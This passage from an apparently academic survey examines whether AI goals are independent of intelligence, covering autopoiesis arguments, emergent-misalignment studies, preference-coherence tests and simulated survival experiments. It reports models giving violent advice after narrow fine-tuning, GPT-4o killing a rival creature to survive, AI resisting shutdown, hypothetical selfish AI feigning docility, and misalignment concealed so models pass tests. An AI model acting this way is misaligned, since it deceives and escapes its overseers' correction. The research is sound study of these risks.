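Evolution added further selectors on top of the early ones. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn that is already hurting it. An animal that can see and remember will avoid the thorn bush before it feels any pain. Humans can also use beliefs, plans and social norms to avoid dangers that are years away. Campbell described this arrangement as a nested hierarchy, because later selectors tend to be more abstract and to anticipate events further in the future.

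A selector is only a stand-in for survival, so it can favor things that don't help a creature survive. People enjoy artificial sweeteners, which provide little or no energy, and most of them know this and like the sweetness anyway. Evolution explains why humans like sweet things, but someone with a diet drink wants a pleasant taste, not to keep their metabolism going. The same distinction applies to friendship, music and curiosity, because a desire can exist because it once helped creatures survive without being a desire for survival.

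*Consciousness* (2025), a paper on the evolution of minds, proposes that new goals and values arose when merely living creatures became conscious, and again when conscious creatures became rational. For conscious animals, the new goals include satisfying needs that they feel. If this is right, a hungry dog wants to stop feeling hungry, a different aim from the one an observer might attribute to a bacterium.

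Heylighen also denies that an organism adds up its values into a single score. Different selectors respond to different circumstances, and they often conflict. Someone who wants to lose weight remembers that goal when slightly hungry but eats without restraint when very hungry. An animal approaching food may hear a twig crack and switch at once from appetite to fear. He considers this inconsistency useful because one concern can keep another from going to extremes.

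On this account, natural selection pushes creatures towards survival and reproduction, but the creatures have many goals. Bruiger can still say that these goals are "loosely subservient" to existence, as he says of the human self, but that would allow them to vary a good deal.

Dog breeding provides some direct evidence. Boudry and Friederich note that breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and some fighting dogs for aggression. These dogs all maintain themselves in the same way, and nothing suggests that their differences in temperament require matching differences in intelligence. Temperament is not quite the same as a final goal, so the example is suggestive at best, but it shows that people can shift the motives of self-maintaining animals in opposite directions.

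### One goal and many levels of intelligence

Even if every agent's only final goal were to exist, agents would still differ enormously in intelligence, as bacteria and people do. On Bostrom's graph, all possible agents would lie on a single line, but they could be anywhere along it, from very stupid to very intelligent.

Bostrom's statement would be false of these agents, because none of them, however intelligent, could have making paperclips as a final goal. That is enough for Bruiger to reject the thesis as written. But the agents' intelligence would not determine their goal. A bacterium that cannot reflect and a brilliant agent would have the same goal because both have to maintain themselves. The argument therefore doesn't support the hope that more intelligence will bring better goals.

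Even the claim that all agents share one goal is a little misleading. Two foxes may each aim at their own survival, but these are different goals, and they conflict if there is only enough food for one.

If only autopoietic systems could become highly intelligent, every superintelligence would have its own existence as its final goal, and goals would not be independent of intelligence. Bruiger comes close to this argument when he says that the notion of general intelligence comes from experience with agents and cannot be separated from that experience. But he also says that superintelligent tools could exist, which suggests otherwise, and he does not explain how the two claims fit together.

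### Machines without a drive of their own

Heylighen agrees with Bruiger that present AI systems are not autopoietic, and he finds this reassuring. A language model stops if the electricity fails, and it does nothing to restore it. The data centre's staff and equipment keep the model running, and their work plays no part in its answers. He calls such a system "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from someone else, and calls people "autotelic" because they can choose goals by consulting their own values.

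Unlike Bruiger, however, Heylighen thinks the machines have some values. He says language models absorb values from human writing and learn preferences from people's feedback on their answers. But they lack the bodily needs that make an animal's values persist. He infers that they have no motive to dominate anyone, since creatures acquired that motive by competing for scarce resources, whereas developers select AI systems for usefulness.

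The inference is sound if only an inner drive can make a system protect itself, but Russell's robot protected its switch without one. A company might also give a system the job of running a computer network that includes the system's own computer. The system would then need to keep itself running to achieve an acquired, external goal. Heylighen objects to this kind of case because of the frame problem, discussed in the previous section, not because the system lacks a drive.

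### Making machines more like people

Michael Cannon, who with Müller made the charge of equivocation discussed earlier, also starts from self-maintenance but recommends almost the opposite of what Bruiger does. His paper *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* draws on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind back to the activity of living. A cell has to distinguish what matters to its survival from what does not, which enactivists call sense-making. They hold that a creature's needs and abilities determine which parts of the world are significant to it.

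Cannon thinks existing approaches to alignment try to state the right objective and let everything relevant follow from it. A machine told to solve climate change might then remove humans, because nothing in the instruction ruled this out. He proposes to start from the kind of being the machine is, and he argues in two stages:

- What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it, and what is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.
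- Beings of a similar kind will share values. So if AI systems and humans were similar kinds of being, they would share values.

He therefore suggests designing AI to be as similar to humans as possible, which he calls "ontological alignment". The machine would have a body, live in a physical and social environment, extend its abilities with tools as people do with smartphones, and be a precarious system that has to keep itself alive.

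The first stage is plausible for basic needs. An entity that never eats has no reason of its own to care about famine. The second stage is weaker, because two beings can care about the same thing and still want opposite outcomes, as the foxes do. Cannon accepts that similarity guarantees nothing. Humans resemble each other closely and have built nuclear weapons to use against each other. He claims only that a machine with human-like needs would understand a problem like climate change, even if it disagreed with people about the solution.

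That is an advantage, but similarity may no longer be necessary for it. Heylighen argues that language models learn what is relevant to people from text, with no body to maintain. Cannon also acknowledges that people want AI partly because it is a tireless machine, and that the more human-like system he proposes would lose some of that advantage. Such a system would also gain a stake in its own survival, which Bruiger wants to keep out of machines.

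### How selection could make machines selfish

Machines might become self-preserving without autopoiesis or careful planning. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that evolutionary forces could give the most influential future AI systems selfish tendencies. Natural selection can occur without flesh or DNA, provided that the members of a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit what made their parents successful. Hendrycks thinks AI systems in a competitive economy meet all three conditions.

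Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions can apply to AI but reply that breeding meets them too. They argue that predicting motives requires knowing who controls reproduction. In the wild, animals that look after themselves tend to leave more young. On a farm, a dog that bites people may be put down, so the same process of variation and inheritance can produce obedience. They regard current AI systems as domesticated, because humans decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be lethal.

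They also say that a selfish AI would have situational awareness, meaning that it understood what it was and how people had trained it, and that its own continued existence would be one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted. Such a system might pretend to be docile to survive selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their reply succeeds against Hendrycks, who needs selection to create the selfishness, but it does not rule out that a system could become deceptive for another reason, such as to protect a quite different goal.

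The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. In passages that Boudry quotes, they object that breeders select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which do not affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. Humans can control animals because of a difference in that ability. They also point out that many people can copy and modify openly released models, so no single party controls the selection.

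Boudry answers that dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, and that many buyers would push AI in many directions. He agrees that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous, and thinks this will plausibly happen at some point. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control.

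The two sides agree that blind selection could make machines selfish, though they disagree about how near the danger is. Their agreement matters for Bruiger's argument. In Tierra, a simulation that Boudry describes, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time over many generations, with no human choosing between them. The programs evolved parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races. They did not build the memory or processors they ran on, so they were replicators but not autopoietic systems in Maturana and Varela's sense. Behaviour that serves a program's own persistence can therefore arise without self-production. It can also arise without much intelligence, since nothing in Tierra comes close to human reasoning.

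A history of selection may be the best explanation for selfishness in living things. Every living cell has such a history and also produces itself, so it is hard to separate the two effects by studying organisms. Viruses and the programs in Tierra evolve by selection without producing themselves, so they can only show what selection does without self-production. To learn whether self-production alone brings a goal of surviving, researchers would need a self-producing machine that had never gone through blind selection.

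### Whether anyone could build an autopoietic machine

Heylighen thinks people are not yet ready to build a self-maintaining system with anything like an organism's complexity. Putting an AI into a robot would not be enough, because a robot's body is mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity and does not have to rebuild itself to persist. He suggests simulating the emergence and evolution of autopoietic networks on computers, which might show how systems come to direct themselves. He also mentions Tomas Veloz's proposal for "aitiopoietic" systems, in which goal-directed behaviour would emerge from a network of causes that sustains itself. He warns that even a good simulation would lack the fine physical and chemical detail that a single bacterium uses.

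An operator can save a simulated cell, let it die and load it again, so its death need not be final. Whether such a cell has anything at stake depends on whether precariousness requires a real risk of permanent loss, which is a matter of definition that a simulation cannot settle.

Living material may be a shorter route. Bruiger quotes the biologists Mo Ebrahimkhani and Michael Levin, who see "no principled reason" why future biobots, machines made from living cells, could not have the same agency as evolved creatures. Genetically modified bacteria already maintain themselves and make insulin for people. But making insulin is hardly the bacteria's goal, and it uses resources, so cells that lose the added gene can often outgrow those that keep it, which manufacturers have to work to prevent. This gives Bruiger's view some support, because it suggests that a purpose imposed on a self-maintaining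 system may not last unless someone keeps enforcing it.

### Whether an agent bent on existing would be safer

If Bruiger is right about agents, an autonomous AI would pursue its own survival rather than make paperclips, and it is not clear that this would be safer. Russell's robot has no reason to prevent being switched off once it has delivered the coffee, and it should let a better robot replace it. An agent whose final goal is to exist never finishes its task and has no reason to accept a replacement. Boudry and Friederich expect selfish AI systems to resist reprogramming and shutdown much as people resist manipulation and death.

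An agent that only wants to survive might at least be easier to bargain with. A paperclip-maker always wants more paperclips, while this agent might be content with a secure power supply and a promise that nobody would delete it, much as many animals rest when they are fed and safe. It would also have a strong reason to keep people alive as long as it depended on them to run power stations and make computer chips.

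But an animal rests partly because it cannot foresee most threats to its life. A superintelligent agent could foresee many, including people who might change their minds about the promise, and removing each threat would slightly improve its chances of survival. Its reason for keeping people alive would also weaken as machines took over the work it needed. Bruiger does not claim that an autopoietic AI would be friendly. He thinks that controlling an agent more intelligent than oneself is "problematic if not impossible" and concludes that nobody should build one.

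## Experiments on whether a model's goals can be set separately from its abilities

Researchers can roughly test whether a language model's final goal can change without affecting its abilities by retraining the model and measuring its behavior and abilities before and after.

### Training, and what counts as a goal

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in billions of human texts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of examples to shape how it responds. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Anyone with a copy of a finished model can fine-tune it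 again, as researchers did in several of the experiments below.

A language model's "goal" could mean the preference it states, the option it consistently picks when forced to choose, or the outcome it brings about across many situations. These can differ. A model might describe honesty as important, pick the honest option on every multiple-choice test, and still write misleading advertisements when a user asks for them. Armstrong's rough test for a goal, which looks for similar outcomes from different starting points, uses the third meaning. The outcomes a model brings about also matter most for safety, but they are the hardest of the three to measure, so many experiments rely on stated preferences and forced choices.

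### Two predictions

In the expected-utility machine described earlier, an engineer could change the goal by editing one line of code. If language models worked like this, fine-tuning could replace a model's goals without changing its abilities. On the possibility reading, the orthogonality thesis requires only that a capable model with a given goal could exist, even if engineers had to train it from scratch. It does not predict that fine-tuning could replace goals in this way, though people often take it to.

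Heylighen, by contrast, expects a model to acquire its values along with its knowledge, because both come from the same human texts. If a user asks a model to complete "Killing innocent people is", it will almost always produce something like "morally wrong", since people who write such sentences usually finish them that way. Heylighen argues that the same thing happens when a model plans. If someone asks for a system that maximises paperclip production, the model might propose new molecular techniques, including some that could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips. But Heylighen puts the probability that it would suggest using human bodies at zero, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

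Heylighen's argument assumes that authors mostly write what their readers will find acceptable. Many do, but people also write thrillers, war propaganda and dialogue for villains, and a model that predicts text well has to predict these too. Human writing therefore teaches a model how both kind and cruel people talk, and the context determines which kind of talk it produces. He accepts that developers also need human feedback and explicit safeguards, and that users may find ways around the safeguards.

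Models also seem to learn some human values better than others. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compares how models and people answer questions about what the norm is in a scenario and what they would personally choose in it. The models matched people better on norms than on personal choices. Telling a model the country and background of the person it should imitate did not consistently help. This fits Heylighen's claim that models absorb human standards from text, though a model can know a standard without acting on it.

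### Rewriting a model's preferences

The simplest test of whether a model's goals are separate from its abilities is to try to replace the goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to give a model the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group selected at random to represent the public. They simulated the assembly by having a language model play citizens with profiles from United States census data. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to choose between pairs of outcomes as the assembly did.

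The model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before the training and 90.6% afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the model still used its preferences when it answered open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire. It named the option it ranked highest 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards.

So fine-tuning can change which options a model prefers, and in this case the change mostly carried over to new questions. The experiment is still a mild test of the orthogonality thesis, because the model already agreed with the assembly on nearly three-quarters of the questions and the assembly's preferences were ordinary political and personal ones. Moving a model between similar sets of human opinions is much easier to reconcile with Heylighen's view than giving it the goal of making paperclips would be. The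 open-ended questions also measure how consistently the model applies its preferences, which is only a small part of its ability.

Instructions are a quicker way to assign a goal. *Propensity Inference* (2026) gave 23 models written goals, each picked at random from a set of eight. The choice of goal had fairly similar effects on models from the same family, and less similar effects on models from different families. The researchers found the results otherwise hard to interpret. If every competent system took up a goal in the same way, it should matter little which company made the model. The similarity within families is therefore weak evidence that training affects how a model takes up a goal.

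### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it do many others. They fine-tuned several models on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts some of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a later version of their study in January 2026.

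Jeremiah Giordani's *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the two control conditions. When the researchers fine-tuned models on secure code, the harmful answers did not appear, so training on code was not enough to cause them. They also did not appear when the training examples presented insecure code as educational, although the models were still learning to produce flawed code. The harmful answers seem to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Writing unsafe code for a security class is part of the job, but giving it to a customer without warning is careless or malicious.

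Other researchers have since produced the effect with different training data. Some used incorrect advice on various subjects. Others rewarded models for exploiting loopholes in how a harmless task was scored. A few used examples that look harmless individually, such as unusual aesthetic preferences.

### Whether the models lost ability

A model that gives worse answers may have lost ability rather than become misaligned. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to distinguish the two. They count a change as emergent misalignment only if it comes from fine-tuning, appears on subjects outside the training data, and does not merely reflect lost ability. For example, a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained to do so does not qualify, because the training data covered that subject.

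The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, which produced 104 retrained models. They tested these on 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice, and left out any question on the same subject as a model's training data. Two other language models scored the answers. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. Misbehaviour barely increased in the controls, so neither fine-tuning in itself nor the prompts can explain much of the effect.

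Domingues and colleagues measure how far misbehaviour moved towards its maximum:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers before the training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. The table gives each model's average over the 13 datasets. Ability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. An answer is coherent if it responds meaningfully to the question.

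| Model | Shift in misbehaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
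| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

In three of the models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B), misbehaviour rose about a fifth of the way to its maximum while test scores improved slightly. This is fairly good evidence that a model's conduct can get much worse while it keeps most of its measured ability. The evidence is weaker for Ministral-3-14B, which changed the most but also lost the most ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes rather than misbehaviour.

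Although Qwen3-8B did as well as before on the ability tests, the share of its answers that were coherent fell by 26.5 percentage points (last column). Domingues and colleagues left incoherent answers out when they measured misbehaviour, so the shifts describe only the coherent ones. They regard the loss of coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning, because it did not rise and fall with misbehaviour across the models.

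This matters for the claim that a goal adds no difficulty beyond its own. The table compares each retrained model with the original, but a fair test would compare it with the control that learned good answers. If the control stayed coherent, the bad conduct would have reduced coherence, but if the control lost just as much coherence, the damage would come from fine-tuning.

Susceptibility had no clear relationship with model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed more than most of the smaller ones, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed at all. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method, which adds small adjustable parts to a network, may have had little effect on Qwen because of its unusual design. In 48 of its 64 layers, the method could not modify the parts that combine information from different words.

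Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, as in the original result, but it doesn't do so reliably. Betley's team had used eight open-ended questions to detect misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on insecure code and asked them the same questions. On average across the models, none of the answers counted as misaligned, though a broader test did find a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might have come out differently.

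### Why narrow training spreads

One proposed explanation is that pretraining leaves a model able to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious character. Some researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that seem to correspond to such a character, and changing these patterns can make a model behave better or worse. Another explanation is that the model responds to the intent implied by the training data, which would explain why training on educational code was harmless. The two explanations are compatible, since the implied intent could determine which character the model adopts.

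Giordani's title suggests a simpler mechanism, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Erosion could explain why a model stops refusing harmful requests, but it doesn't easily explain why one would recommend violence to someone who only asked how to make money. Refusal rates also changed little in the EMERGE experiments, where no model's average over the datasets moved by more than about six percentage points. Other researchers look for an explanation in the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody can yet test the explanations against one another, because the evidence for each comes from different data, models and training methods.

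Retrained models that misbehave at the same rate often do so in different ways, which would be surprising if one malicious character were responsible. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of retrained models with identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the shifts for at least one kind of behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Deception accounted for most of the largest differences. The models that misbehaved most had more similar profiles, but perhaps only because they had less room to differ. So fine-tuning may bring out several characters, or something less unified than a character.

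### What this means for separable goals

Training a language model on insecure code changed its views on violence as well as how it writes code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, counts against the idea that a model's goals are a separate part of it. Heylighen is right that models learn values and knowledge together. The same parameters contribute to a model's knowledge, skill and conduct, so an engineer who adjusts them for one purpose can't be sure what else will change.

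But his conclusion that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models is much harder to accept. The misaligned models also learned from human text, yet a modest amount of further training made many of them give answers that hardly any developer would want, while they kept most of their measured abilities. Learning human values along with human knowledge therefore does not guarantee that a model will act on the good values.

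The experiments support the possibility reading for moderate ability combined with bad conduct, but less so for ability combined with bad final goals. A model that recommends electrocution in one conversation and answers normally in the next is not pursuing harm by whatever means are available. By Armstrong's test, it may have no goal of harming people.

The bad conduct is also recognisably human, since the bigotry, lies and fantasies of domination these models produce are all common in human writing. Heylighen could fairly reply that this confirms his view that a model's values come from text, even though the values are the wrong ones. The experiments do not show whether anyone could train a language model to care about something people have never cared about.

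### Whether preferences become more coherent

An agent with a definite goal should make choices that are consistent with each other. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether 23 models do this, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They swapped the order of the options so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference.

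They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the language model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability. If a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. The better such utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the preferences are.

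The fit improved as models became larger. Mazeika and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model prefers one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The largest language models produced cycles less than 1% of the time. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, and on open-ended questions they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

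More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another's. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers pretrain them on much the same text. If so, the result supports Heylighen's account of where values come from, and it counts against the tendency reading for this family of models, since their preferences varied with their abilities. It does not count against the possibility reading, because the same researchers changed a model's preferences by fine-tuning it.

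Some of the shared preferences would worry most people. Mazeika and colleagues' calculations of how GPT-4o traded one outcome against another implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had changed greatly. Bostrom expects this from a goal-directed agent because it has reason to keep its present goals. However, larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Mazeika and colleagues add that they have not shown that models actively resist changes to their values.

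### Whether the preferences are real

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that some of these preferences came from how the researchers asked about them. They had GPT-4o compare human lives in 11 countries using two versions of a rating scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported. When a five-point scale allowed it to answer "no preference", it did so for every pair of countries.

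The neutral answers are hard to interpret. GPT-4o may be indifferent between lives in different countries, in which case a forced choice could make a trivial association look like a preference. Or its training may have taught it to answer sensitive questions neutrally while leaving a bias that affects it in other circumstances. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences among films, defends forced choice for the second reason, but accepts that the answers can be unstable and need checking. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether nationality affects how the model treats people when it makes real decisions and nobody is asking about nationality.

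Khan and colleagues also found instability in other areas. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the order of the possible answers, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating significantly changed its apparent preferences on three of six cultural traits.

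These results are compatible with the finding about coherence, since Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the order of the options, and random noise would make cycles more common, not less. But a model can rank 500 outcomes consistently in one format and differently in another, so coherence within a format doesn't show that the model has a single set of goals. People's preferences also depend somewhat on wording, but most people don't lose a strong preference when a questionnaire gains a fifth box. Until researchers find similar preferences across formats and in models' actions, the safer conclusion is that larger models give more consistent answers, not that they have more definite goals.

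### Self-preservation without instructions

Bruiger claims that a system that is not autopoietic will not protect itself unless someone tells it to. Researchers can test this directly on language models, which are not autopoietic. If he is right, the models should not try to survive without such an instruction.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight language models control simulated creatures on a grid. A creature used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, gained 50 when it found food, and died if it ran out. It could also share energy with its neighbours, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. Masumori and Ikegami explained these rules to the models but did not tell them to keep their creatures alive.

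In their harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two creatures side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. They recorded how often one attacked the other, then repeated the test with an added sentence to tell the model that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they instructed a model to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The route was either safe or crossed a poisoned area, and they warned the model that a creature stepping on the poison would die soon.

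| Model | Attacked the other creature | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure by a safe route | Went for the treasure through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
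| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Some models acted to keep their creatures alive without being told to. GPT-4o attacked in most trials. Masumori and Ikegami quote one attacking model, which they don't name, as writing that taking the other creature's energy might be the only way to survive. These results contradict Bruiger's prediction if it is about behaviour. But five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among those that never attacked, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half of its trials.

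The samples also seem small. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the sentence about a game and in one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear by chance about 8% of the time.

A model that refuses to cross the poison in the treasure test does not necessarily put survival above its task. A dead creature can't collect treasure, and the warning that it would die "soon" did not make clear whether it would have time to reach the treasure. A model that cared only about the treasure might therefore avoid the poison, just as Russell's robot disables its off switch in order to fetch the coffee. A better test would guarantee that the creature could deliver the treasure before it died. Even without that guarantee, three models crossed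 the poison every time, as one would expect of a tool that follows orders.

The test with no food avoids this problem, because the models had no task for which survival would be useful. The instructions still emphasised survival by describing death, explaining how to kill a neighbour for its energy, listing each creature's age as "steps survived", and asking for its "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour with some milder wordings for the attack, but the rest of the scene remained a struggle for survival. In one run, the creatures controlled by GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign of a reproductive drive. But reproduction was one of the few available actions, so a model that sometimes picked it for no particular reason would also produce a growing population.

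### Imitation of human text

Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. A model that learned to predict such text would continue a story about starving creatures the way people usually tell it, with some characters fighting and others sharing. This explains why the models behaved so differently from one another, since each company's fine-tuning may favour one kind of character over the other.

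Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct because it mostly disappeared when the model was told it was playing a game. This evidence is less decisive. People write differently about games and about starvation, so imitation predicts the same result. A system that did care about its own survival might also become less aggressive if told that the danger was fictional. With or without the mention of a game, the model had nothing at stake, since it carried on as before when its creature died.

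If imitation is the right explanation, Bruiger can keep his claim about what goals are, because the model would only be reproducing the concern for survival of the people who wrote the texts. But he could no longer infer that such systems will try to preserve themselves only if someone tells them to. Researchers have also observed some AI systems resisting attempts to shut them down. If an operator can't switch a system off, the practical problem is the same whether the system fears death or imitates someone who does.

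A model that imitates human text could also acquire ambition, rivalry and the will to survive without having evolved them. This is a problem for Heylighen, who finds it reassuring that language models have no evolved motive to dominate people. Heylighen could answer that these acquired motives would lack the force of an animal's needs and would disappear when the conversation ended. That is plausible for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but less reassuring for a system that works on a task for days, because a motive that lasts only as long as the task can still affect it.

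### Extrapolating to more capable systems

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more coherent preferences and were less open to changing them, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility to emergent misalignment. Larger models also tend to have newer designs and more careful fine-tuning, so even a smooth trend with size may have little to do with intelligence.

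The models in all these studies learned from human text, so the studies can't show what would happen if a system gained most of its ability in another way, such as by practising tasks in a simulated world. Heylighen's account predicts that such a system would have fewer human values, which the orthogonality thesis allows but does not predict. None of these experiments has produced a highly capable system with a stable, non-human final goal, such as Bostrom's paperclip-maker. The researchers were not trying to build one, so this is little evidence that one couldn't exist.

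Testing may also become less reliable as systems improve. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, misaligned goals may be hard to detect because advanced systems are complex and difficult to interpret, and because a system with such goals may have an incentive to hide them. Researchers have already seen a simple version of this problem, without any sign of deliberate deceit. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Jan Dubiński and others in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only concealed it. The treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. The researchers could find those cues because they knew what was in the original training data. With a more capable system whose goals nobody had set on purpose, they would not know which cues to try.

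## Alignment as control in both directions

In the experiments on language models, influence ran only from the researchers to the model, which they retrained before measuring the result. Bruiger regards this as one half of a struggle for mutual control. The other half is the inverse problem, in which an AI aligns people's values with goals that seem arbitrary or harmful to them. He calls the alignment project a quest for "control without being controlled".

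His own distinction between agents and tools makes this picture harder to apply. In his view a tool has no goals, so it can't take part in a struggle. If a shop's recommendation program gets customers to spend more, the shop is controlling the customers through the program. Two-way control in the strict sense would need an autopoietic AI, which nobody has built.

The inverse problem doesn't require the program to have a goal, though. A news site might reward its program for clicks, and the program might learn that angry readers click more and show them articles that keep them angry. Nobody at the company wanted angrier readers, but the readers' attitudes have shifted towards whatever raises the program's score.

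### Whether intelligence is power

Bruiger also defines intelligence in terms of control. He writes that A is more intelligent than B when "the power of A over B exceeds the power of B over A". He thinks intelligence testing isolates a few abilities from the social world in which creatures use them and treats those abilities as a property of the individual. Since much of any creature's world consists of other intelligent beings, he prefers to define intelligence by how creatures affect one another.

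This definition fits the worry about what AI might do to people, but it gives odd results. A kidnapper who locks up a physicist has more power over her than she has over him, but that does not make him more intelligent. Power can also run in a circle. A minister may control a department, which controls a contractor, who controls the minister through a damaging secret. None of the three would then count as the most intelligent, and there would be no single scale of intelligence to use as an axis of Bostrom's graph.

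Because the definition equates intelligence with power, it also prevents us from using one to explain the other, as people do when they fear that an AI could gain power because it plans and predicts so well. Bruiger's warning that people may be unable to control a more intelligent agent is similarly close to a tautology under his definition. It leaves open whether people could control a machine that merely plans better than they do.

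The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) lists conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and moderate power as separate conditions for an AI to pose a catastrophic risk. Separating reasoning from power is more useful for safety, because people can then build a system that reasons well and deny it the power to act on its conclusions.

### Principals and agents

Economists have long studied a milder version of the control problem. A principal, such as a homeowner, appoints an agent, such as an estate agent, to act on their behalf. The homeowner wants the best price, but the estate agent may want a quick sale. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that the value alignment problem has the same formal structure.

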